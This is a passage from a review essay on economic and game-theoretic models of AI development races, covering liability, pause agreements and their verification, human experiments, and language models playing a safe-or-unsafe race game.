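With this liability, a single firm makes the choice that is best for society. Two competing firms may still rush, because each also wants to take customers from the other. In the example with identical flaws, the liability would have to rise from 100 to about 115 to remove the rushed equilibrium if the first mover's share is 70 percent, and to about 131 if it is 80 percent. But the same increase could make firms wait too long where tests are weaker.

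Liability also works only if firms expect to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. If the regulator puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent and the developer puts it at 2 percent, a liability of 500 has an expected cost of 50 by the regulator's estimate but only 10 by the developer's. A cap on liability further weakens the incentive to invest in safety.

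A tax charged in advance could correct for developers' optimism, but the regulator would have to know what each developer believed. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

The problem is worst for a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore proposes that a company deposit money before release and lose it if it releases a system without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. Only the first mover can lose the deposit, so it can deter a company from going first, which the shared loss from a catastrophe cannot do. With two companies, the deposit has to be twice the loss each would suffer to make the first mover wait as long as society would want, because a catastrophe would hurt both.

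The paper acknowledges that no company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still delay release somewhat, and the rule could work better for severe but survivable accidents. But a company that expected to dominate the world by winning might decide that even a very large deposit was worth losing.

### Reducing the advantage, or restricting the release

Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of moving first, for instance through public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. These aims may conflict, because if many companies built on the same open model, their products would share more flaws. Qi also finds that a leading company may release sooner if it expects a slower rival to publish an open model.

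Sharing the prize is a more direct way to remove the pressure to release too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives an example in which release costs 10, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The second mover must then get 40 percent of the prize to remove the pressure, or about 49 percent if each player would lose 1,000. With an equal split, nobody would take on the cost of going first. The paper argues that this risk is acceptable because a delay is easier to recover from than a catastrophe.

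A smaller first-mover advantage can also lead firms to wait too long instead of releasing too early. In Choi and colleagues' model, if the chance of an unsafe system is 60 percent, firms may release too early when the first mover keeps 80 percent of the market and may wait too long when it keeps 70 percent.

Governments may have little control over either the first-mover advantage or the similarity of AI systems. In that case, Choi and colleagues think direct rules based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified. In Qi's model, a minimum standard set at the socially best level of quality brings both firms up to that level, because neither can gain by releasing below it. However, the regulator would have to be able to measure quality, and companies might release earlier in countries without the standard.

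Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule for cases where nobody knows the risk yet. The regulator either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. They compare the limited test to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. They model only one developer, but a rule that binds every firm should also reduce firms' fear of missing out.

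A firm can also limit early access to people who can prevent harm. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory whose system could help both software defenders and attackers. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers need only exploit the flaw, so giving both sides the system at once favours the attackers. In simulations based on estimates from language models, the laboratory chose to give defenders early access in 80 to 95 percent of cases.

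In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) finds that full liability is not always best in such cases. In that model, a bank repairs its software while an attacker looks for a way in. Higher liability makes the bank spend more on repairs, but the attacker expects this and hurries, so the extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer period of exclusive access justifies higher liability, because the bank can make more repairs before the attack begins.

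Competition makes it harder for firms to maintain a limited release stage. Qi finds that firms shorten this stage as the first-mover advantage grows, because they then lose more of the market for each week they restrict access.

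## When rivals can watch each other and slow down

If Alder paused its work and Birch noticed, Birch could pause too, and the two might avoid a disaster without a regulator. Watching a rival didn't help in Han and colleagues' short race, because by the time a firm responded to its rival's shortcut, it had already lost the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's two models have no finish line. Profits change gradually as firms pull ahead or fall behind, so a firm loses only a little by waiting to see what its rival does.

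### Why one firm stops when the other does

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that develop AI at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on how far the leading firm has got, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. The risk comes from building more advanced systems, not from using existing ones, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

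Suppose Birch has stopped and Alder, which is level with it, is deciding whether to work for another month. The work would raise all of Alder's future profits by 3 percent, and the hazard rate is 2 percent a month. If those profits are worth 100, continuing gives Alder a 98 percent chance of 103, or about 101 on average, so it continues. At a hazard rate of 4 percent, continuing would be worth about 99, and Alder would stop. A firm whose rival has stopped therefore continues as long as the proportional gain in profit exceeds the hazard rate. Its patience makes no difference, because the gain and the risk both apply to its entire future profit.

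If Alder stops while Birch keeps working, Alder still faces the 4 percent hazard from Birch's work and loses its own 3 percent gain. The firms therefore face a coordination problem once the hazard is higher than the gain.

This problem goes away if each firm can see immediately when the other stops. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.5 percent a month and doubles every year, reaching 3 percent after 31 months. If Alder stops then, Birch sees that it is the only firm still working and has nothing to gain from going further, so it stops too. Alder can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger. In every equilibrium, both firms stop by month 31.

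Month 31 is still much later than the firms would like to stop. Suppose one point of the 3 percent monthly gain comes from a growing market and the other two from taking the rival's customers. When both firms advance together, neither takes the other's customers, so each gains only 1 percent a month. With a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard reached 1 percent, after 12 months. The chance of a disaster by then is about 8 percent, compared with 35 percent by month 31. The model also has equilibria where the firms stop at different times, but with these figures the leader would still continue for at least about 25 months.

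### When news of a pause travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses ground and is still exposed to a disaster. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and under it a disaster is eventually certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so a long delay makes the worst outcome possible but not inevitable.

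When all the rates are constant, an endless race is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(h − u + y)/(r·u),

where h is the hazard rate, u is the gain in profit from a firm's own progress, y is the loss from its rival's progress and r is the discount rate. With h at 4 percent a month, u at 3 and y and r both at 2, the critical delay is 50 months. The news would have to take more than four years, although a disaster would come after about two on average. The delay can be this long because a joint stop is worth two and a half times as much to each firm as an endless race, so even a modest chance that the rival will find out in time justifies stopping first.

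A company would surely hear about a rival's public halt sooner than that, so slow news is a weak explanation for endless racing between firms that trust each other's judgment. Verifying the halt is the harder problem, because a real company might announce one and continue in secret. In the model, a firm that receives the news knows for certain that its rival has stopped.

When firms learn quickly what their rivals are doing, each would still prefer to stop second. But holding out gains a firm only a small lead before its rivals find out, so the shorter that delay, the less the firms overshoot the stopping point.

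Faster news can make matters worse if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. Each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, firms that are willing to stop can do so together on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping becomes possible again.

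When two firms agree to stop together, either can break the agreement by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped. If that news travels slowly, waiting is dangerous because the firm has to keep racing in the meantime. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. A firm benefits from stopping first and relying on the other to follow only when news travels very fast.

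This reversal requires extreme distrust. In the example, it happens only if each firm thinks there is about a 7 to 12 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If they put the chance at 50 percent and news takes 7 months to reach them, two firms that are both willing to stop have less than a 1 percent chance of racing forever. Faster detection helps companies that have even moderate confidence in each other.

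### Pausing until safety research catches up

A permanent stop is a lot to ask of a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research raises the threshold for safe capability at a fixed rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that lasts until safety research catches up, even if they pause. Two firms can avoid all risk by *pacing*, or advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

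Suppose again that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by 3 percent a month and its rival's progress lowers it by 2 percent. Suppose also that safety research moves at half of top speed and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. Each firm's profit then grows by 1 percent a month if both race and by 0.5 percent if both pace, so racing together adds 0.5 percentage points a month. If the hazard is lower than that, both firms would choose to race even if they trusted each other completely.

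If the hazard is above 0.5 percent, both firms would rather pace. They can sustain this if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other breaks away. But up to a hazard of 1.5 percent, racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up half of its own 3 percent growth, and the danger returns as soon as the rival passes the threshold. Above 1.5 percent, even a short period of safety is worth the lost growth, so an endless race is no longer an equilibrium.

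In general, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(u − y) and (1 − g)u, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. For the same profits, they are:

| Speed of safety research | Only racing if the monthly hazard is below | Racing or pacing if it is between | Only pacing if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of top speed | 0.9% | 0.9% and 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.75% and 2.25% | 2.25% |
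| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 0.25% and 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.3% |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. When the research is slow, they accept a lot of danger. In the first row, two firms would choose to race at any hazard below 0.9 percent a month, or about 10 percent a year.

The middle range exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If y were zero, the two boundaries would be the same, and the firms would race or slow down according to what was best for both. The more of its profit a firm gains at its rival's expense, the wider the range in which both want to slow down but may race anyway.

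### Work that rivals cannot see

AI companies develop and use systems internally before they release them. In a further version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases its new system. A firm can then agree to pace but race in secret until the delay runs out. If safety research moves at half of top speed and the delay is 12 months, the cheating firm gains a lead of six months' full-speed work before its rival can react. Even if the rival then races too, it never closes the gap.

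How much delay an agreement can survive depends on the hazard. With the same profits and a discount rate of 2 percent a month, the model's formulas give these limits:

| Monthly hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which both firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | pacing is impossible |
| 0.6% | 7 months |
| 0.8% | 22 months |
| 1.0% | 41 months |
| 1.2% | 68 months |
| 1.5% or more | any delay |

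Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the hazard is just high enough for the firms to want an agreement. It also matters more in a fast race. If every monthly rate in the example tripled, including the discount rate, each limit would fall to a third of its value, and the 22 months would become about 7.

Firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that they could let an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, track their unreleased work. The model probably understates the value of this disclosure, because it assumes that hidden systems produce no profit or danger until release. If a company could use a hidden system to speed up its research, it would gain more from cheating, and the danger could begin before its rivals knew about the system.

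The time available to respond to cheating may also shrink during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to stop advancing AI, one of them six months behind the other. Their computing power still doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but if it cheats two years in, it needs less than six. As this time shrinks, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's illustrative example, this happens about 19 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months.

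Closely matched rivals have less time. From the start, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement in the example would not be sustainable at all, a serious problem for AI companies with similar resources. A long pause would need steadily better monitoring, or limits on how much computing power companies have as well as on how they use it.

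### When information makes a race worse

Knowing whether a rival has slowed down helps a firm, but knowing how capable the rival is can be harmful. Armstrong and colleagues found that two teams took more risk when they could see each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this effect depends on how much a small lead matters.

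They use the same trade-off between safety and performance, with two states as the competitors, but add an element of luck. If the states' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁)/(e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. Suppose that two equally capable states choose the same safety level, and one then lowers its level by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 62 percent if m is 5, to 73 percent if m is 10, and to 99 percent if m is 50.

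When capabilities are public, states can see how far apart they are. Cutting corners is unlikely to change the result if the gap is wide, but it could decide the race if the gap is narrow. In the main numerical example, public knowledge lowers the overall risk when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and raises it above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive in their final stages, when it is clear what work remains. If so, publishing capabilities could raise the risk just when the technology is close.

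Two Cold War examples illustrate the two effects. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly revealed a close race, and the United States gave new priority to its delayed satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer only one historical case for each combination of information and capability gap, so these cases do little to test the model.

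The conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's results is smaller than it looks, because the states in this model choose their safety levels once and can't respond to each other. They can use information to see how much they would gain by cutting corners, but not to enforce a bargain. For AI companies, the safest arrangement might be an evaluator who confirms that each company is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close they are. This could be difficult, because checking the pace means measuring capabilities.

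Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the firms have equal abilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that can arise when one side is ahead. In its model, two states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe for both. For some values of the loss from a catastrophe and of the gap between the states, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Trust would not help, since the laggard prefers to race even when certain that the leader will pause.

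A laggard may need something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a deal can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because either side can end it if the other stops cooperating.

### Promises backed by penalties

Companies could also promise to be safe and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this option to the short race between two firms. Before the race, each firm decides whether to commit to safety, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. If a firm then takes shortcuts, its rival or an institution slows it down. A firm that refuses to commit can take shortcuts without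 penalty.

Refusing to commit gains a firm nothing, because a committed firm also takes shortcuts when its rival refuses. With the payoffs of Alder and Birch's first game, two firms that commit and keep their promise get 50 each, and if either refuses, both get 30. Without the option to commit, an unsafe firm could earn 60 against a safe one. With that option, a firm can get a safe rival only by making a promise itself, which exposes it to the penalty for breaking it.

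Under these payoffs, firms that commit displace firms that refuse whenever two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones. This holds at every risk level from the bottom of the dilemma zone upwards, so the zone disappears if the penalty deters all cheating. At lower risks, firms that refuse to commit displace those that do, and are better off for it. A regulator who punished every shortcut would prevent this, so Han and colleagues see voluntary commitments as a way to avoid overregulation when nobody knows the risk in advance.

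The penalty has to slow the cheat a lot and the firm that imposes it only a little. In the simulations, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it slows the honest firm from 1 to 0.7, that firm still wins. If imposing it stops the honest firm completely, some cheats survive in the population. An institution could impose the penalty so that the honest firm keeps its speed, but it would then have much the same job as a regulator who slows down firms caught cheating.

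Enforcement would be harder in practice than in the model. In the model, a firm learns with certainty after one round that its rival has cheated, but real companies can hide a skipped test for months. The model also has only two firms in each race. If five companies had to agree before any was bound, a single refusal would leave the other four unbound.

### What is left for government to do

These models weaken the argument that companies can never restrain themselves. Companies may slow down out of self-interest if a disaster would ruin them too and each can quickly tell whether the others are keeping an agreement. The executives who called for a joint slowdown in 2026 could therefore have been sincere.

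However, the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models know the hazard rate exactly. With safety research at half of top speed, a company that believed the hazard was 0.4 percent a month when it was actually 1.2 percent would race where a better-informed company would be willing to pace. The models' lack of a finish line also matters. If a single breakthrough could settle the race, a company that reacted even slightly late might lose nearly everything, so watching its rivals would protect it much less.

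A greater hazard can make a firm less willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which the hazard remains after both firms stop. Stopping then only keeps the hazard from growing, so a firm continues as long as its proportional gain exceeds the monthly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose the gain is 3 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent and the hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. At a hazard of 1 percent, the ratio is 3.3 percent and the firm stops. At a hazard of 3 percent, the ratio is 2 percent and the firm continues, because the higher hazard has already reduced the future value it would risk.

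When companies want to slow down but can't rely on each other to do so, a government could check that each one is keeping to the agreed pace, give evaluators access to unreleased systems and enforce the penalties that companies have accepted. It may not need to search for unsafe companies. This would be a smaller task than deciding the right speed for the whole industry, though it would require much of the same information.

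Where the hazard is low enough for the companies to prefer racing, they would keep racing even if they trusted each other completely and could see everything their rivals did. The companies in these models count only their own losses. Suppose the public's losses from a disaster are ten times the companies' losses. With safety research at half of top speed, pacing is better for the companies and the public together at any hazard above about 0.045 percent a month, or roughly half a percent a year, but the companies prefer to race until the hazard is eleven times as high. The gap between these two thresholds is narrower if the public also gains from faster progress. Within that gap, only a rule from outside, or liability for the public's losses, would slow the companies down.

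## Experiments with people and with language models

The models in the earlier sections assume that firms either work out their best response or copy whoever earns more. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han had volunteers play for money in a short version of the race modelled by Han and colleagues.

### How people played

The researchers recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more than Safe, whatever the opponent did. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants split the prize.

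Only participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything, including their earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the participant's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum chance, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

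These are the average earnings for participants who make the same choice in every round:

| Average earnings in units | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a safe opponent | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe against an unsafe opponent | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against a safe opponent | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe against an unsafe opponent | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

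At 10 percent there is no real dilemma, because two unsafe participants earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 percent, the unsafe pair earns less than half as much as the safe pair, and at 90 percent it loses almost everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main prediction, that participants would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The results did not support it. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both treatments. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than six or seven percentage points, or slightly more if one allows for paired participants influencing each other.

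Attitudes to risk did not predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment later, and those participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two treatments is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for the pairing and for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The treatments also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants at 10 percent risk but 23 percent at 60 percent risk.

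People may have ignored the change from 60 to 90 percent because the maximum applies only to someone who always chooses Unsafe. Suppose your opponent is safe throughout a nine-round race. If you choose Unsafe just once, you finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Your setback risk is 10 percent under the higher maximum and about 7 percent under the lower, so you would earn on average about 99 and 103 units respectively, compared with 59 for staying safe. A participant who saw this had almost the same reason to take a shortcut in both treatments.

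The experiment also had no treatment without a rival. Choosing Unsafe pays more per round even for someone who doesn't care about winning, so the results don't show how much of the 56 percent came from competition.

### What came before an unsafe choice

When their planned comparisons found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory results are more likely to be due to chance, because researchers can look for many patterns and report the ones they find. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

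Participants tended to follow their opponents, which was the clearest pattern. A participant who had chosen Safe while the opponent chose Unsafe was more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round. The coefficient is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

This may overstate how much people react to each other. Some pairs chose Unsafe more than others throughout, and in those pairs an unsafe choice by one participant will often precede an unsafe choice by the other, even without causing it. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Its coefficient is only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. They warn against reading any of these figures as the causal effect of one move on the next.

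In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, the effect of position depends on what both participants did in the previous round, although the title mentions only falling behind. The next table adds up the published coefficients to show how the odds of choosing Unsafe change for each step a participant is ahead.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
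| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Participant chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Participant chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both participants chose Safe, the one who was ahead tended to stay safe and the one who was behind tended to switch to Unsafe. The paper's title refers to this pattern, which is only just significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression omits the participant's first-round choice. Participants who had just chosen Unsafe seem, if anything, more likely to have repeated it when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, position had no clear effect.

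Leaders might look reckless in such data because people who often choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The lead is then a result of their habit rather than a cause of it.

The rules of the game also make shortcuts attractive to a participant who is behind. Only a participant who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. A real AI company that is behind and cuts its testing could still cause a disaster. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much caution a trailing company would show, even if "fear of falling behind" partly explains the participants' choices.

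Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. But these variables together explain little of what people did from one round to the next.

### A model fitted to the results

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the opponent's previous move, and start with Unsafe and then copy. They added the last strategy because many participants had started with Unsafe and then responded to their opponents. As in Han and colleagues' model, strategies spread by imitation, and players sometimes switch at random.

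In its standard form, this model predicted people's choices poorly. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that, when players imitate higher earners fairly reliably, it predicts Unsafe play 99 percent of the time at 10 percent risk, 98 percent at 60 percent risk and 2 percent at 90 percent risk. But people's choices hardly changed between 60 and 90 percent risk.

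The collapse comes from the rule that a player who is behind can't suffer a setback. At 90 percent, the best strategy is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Against an unsafe opponent, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race, losing it but never risking a setback.

To match the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak and random switching more common in their model. In the version that fits best, a player who earns 50 units less than another copies that player only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, with more Unsafe play at 10 percent risk than at 60 or 90 percent, and little difference between those two.

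Such a fit is not hard to achieve. If players picked one of the four strategies at random, they would choose Unsafe in half of all moves in a nine-round race. The participants' averages were between 56 and 64 percent, so a model in which earnings only slightly influence the choice of strategy will come close. The model has only three treatments to match, and its strategies come from the same data. It also leaves out position in the race, which the paper treats as one of its main findings.

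The 10 percent treatment is a partial exception. The revised model predicted that a lower risk would produce a clearer difference, and Fernández Domingos and Han then collected the 10 percent data to check. The prediction was right about the direction, but almost any theory in which people dislike losing their earnings would have made it. Conditional strategies are compatible with what people did, but a new experiment would be needed to show that people use them.

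### Language models in the same race

In 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Five were small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself.

The models differed far more from one another than any of the human treatments did. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average of 56, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. For the five smaller models, Pham and colleagues also give the rates at each level of risk:

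| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models barely changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing Unsafe nearly always at 10 percent risk and almost never at 90 percent. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests that it mostly avoided Unsafe at 60 percent too. Under the payoffs above, this pattern is close to the best joint policy for two identical players at each level of risk.

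People were much more varied. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns in how people and models played the first five rounds, and these covered 87 percent of the players. People used all eleven, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the patterns, so although it matched the human average, it didn't behave much like people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was little help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

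Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks, on a six-step scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had made practically no difference. The two results are not really comparable, though, because a description in the prompt works as an order, unlike a person's own attitude to risk.

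Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In Han and colleagues' theory, more competitors make shortcuts attractive at higher levels of risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the payoffs per round and the prompt length also changed with the number of players.

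In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which looks like the fear of falling behind. When its instructions described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem described above for people, which is that players who often choose Unsafe end up in the lead.

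It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on the story in the prompt. When the prompt described a technology race, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under other stories with identical rules it did so up to about a third of the time. A model may prefer an option because it is labeled "Safe", and the human participants saw the same labels, so they could have been affected too.

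None of this is good evidence about how the people who run AI companies would behave. The results would matter more if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, because two companies using different models might then behave very differently in the same race.

### Role-played races

Many of the volunteers in the human experiment probably knew little about AI. Expert players are more common in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and in four the players were staff of AI companies.

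Players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, the teams secretly choose policies and divide their research effort among projects, some of which make AI safer. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Those that aimed for the most advanced AI usually put most of their effort into capabilities and left safety until very late, when they hurried to fill the gaps or tried to get governments to pay. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and when the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one would not. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.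 Games were most likely to end well when players recognised the danger early, built up trust over years and then signed agreements with strict verification, though the outcome usually still depended on a roll of the dice.

This closely resembles the theory, partly because the designers had similar ideas. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Teams have formal victory conditions, and each session has a last turn. Players have no future to protect after that turn, so they probably take risks near the end that a company's managers would not.

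The evidence is also informal. It consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, so words like "usually" and "in quite a few games" can't be turned into probabilities. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of the biases in this evidence.

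The sessions are more useful for finding moves that the mathematical models leave out. Firms in those models can't steal a rival's research, attack a leader or persuade a government to pay for their safety work. Players did all of these things without a script. The late rush to do safety work also suggests a shortcut that the models leave out. A company may fully intend to do the work but postpone it until too little time is left.

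### Testing the prize and the timeline

In the human experiment, every race had a prize of 100 units and an expected length of nine rounds, and Pham and colleagues kept both figures. Neither study therefore tests the central claim about AI companies, that a larger prize or a shorter race leads to more shortcuts.

A fairly small change to the design would test it. Researchers could keep the maximum risk at 90 percent and randomly assign pairs to four combinations of prize and expected length. The table shows what a participant who always makes the same choice would earn on average against an opponent who is always unsafe.

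| Prize | Expected rounds | Earnings from Unsafe | Earnings from Safe | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Unsafe |
| 30 | 9 | 3.3 | 5.4 | Safe |
| 100 | 27 | 10.4 | 16.2 | Safe |
| 300 | 27 | 20.4 | 16.2 | Unsafe |

Safe is the better reply to a safe opponent in all four cases. Both players choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium only if the prize is large relative to the length of the race. If people follow this logic, Unsafe play should fall when the prize shrinks or the race gets longer, and return when both the prize and the length triple.

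People might instead consider the gain from a single unsafe move against a safe opponent, which is roughly half the prize however long the race is. They would then respond to the prize but not to the timeline. The treatment with a prize of 100 and 27 expected rounds would separate the two explanations.

The experiment would also need a treatment in which people play alone, to measure the effect of competition. Losers should face the risk of a setback too, so that people who fall behind still have a reason to be careful, though this would change the payoffs in the table. Longer races also give people more time to learn, so the fairest comparison would be between the opening rounds, especially the first, when nobody has yet seen what the opponent does. Judging by how much participants varied in the existing data, about 90 people per treatment would be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage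 points, and about 360 to detect a difference of five. More would be needed if paired participants behave alike.

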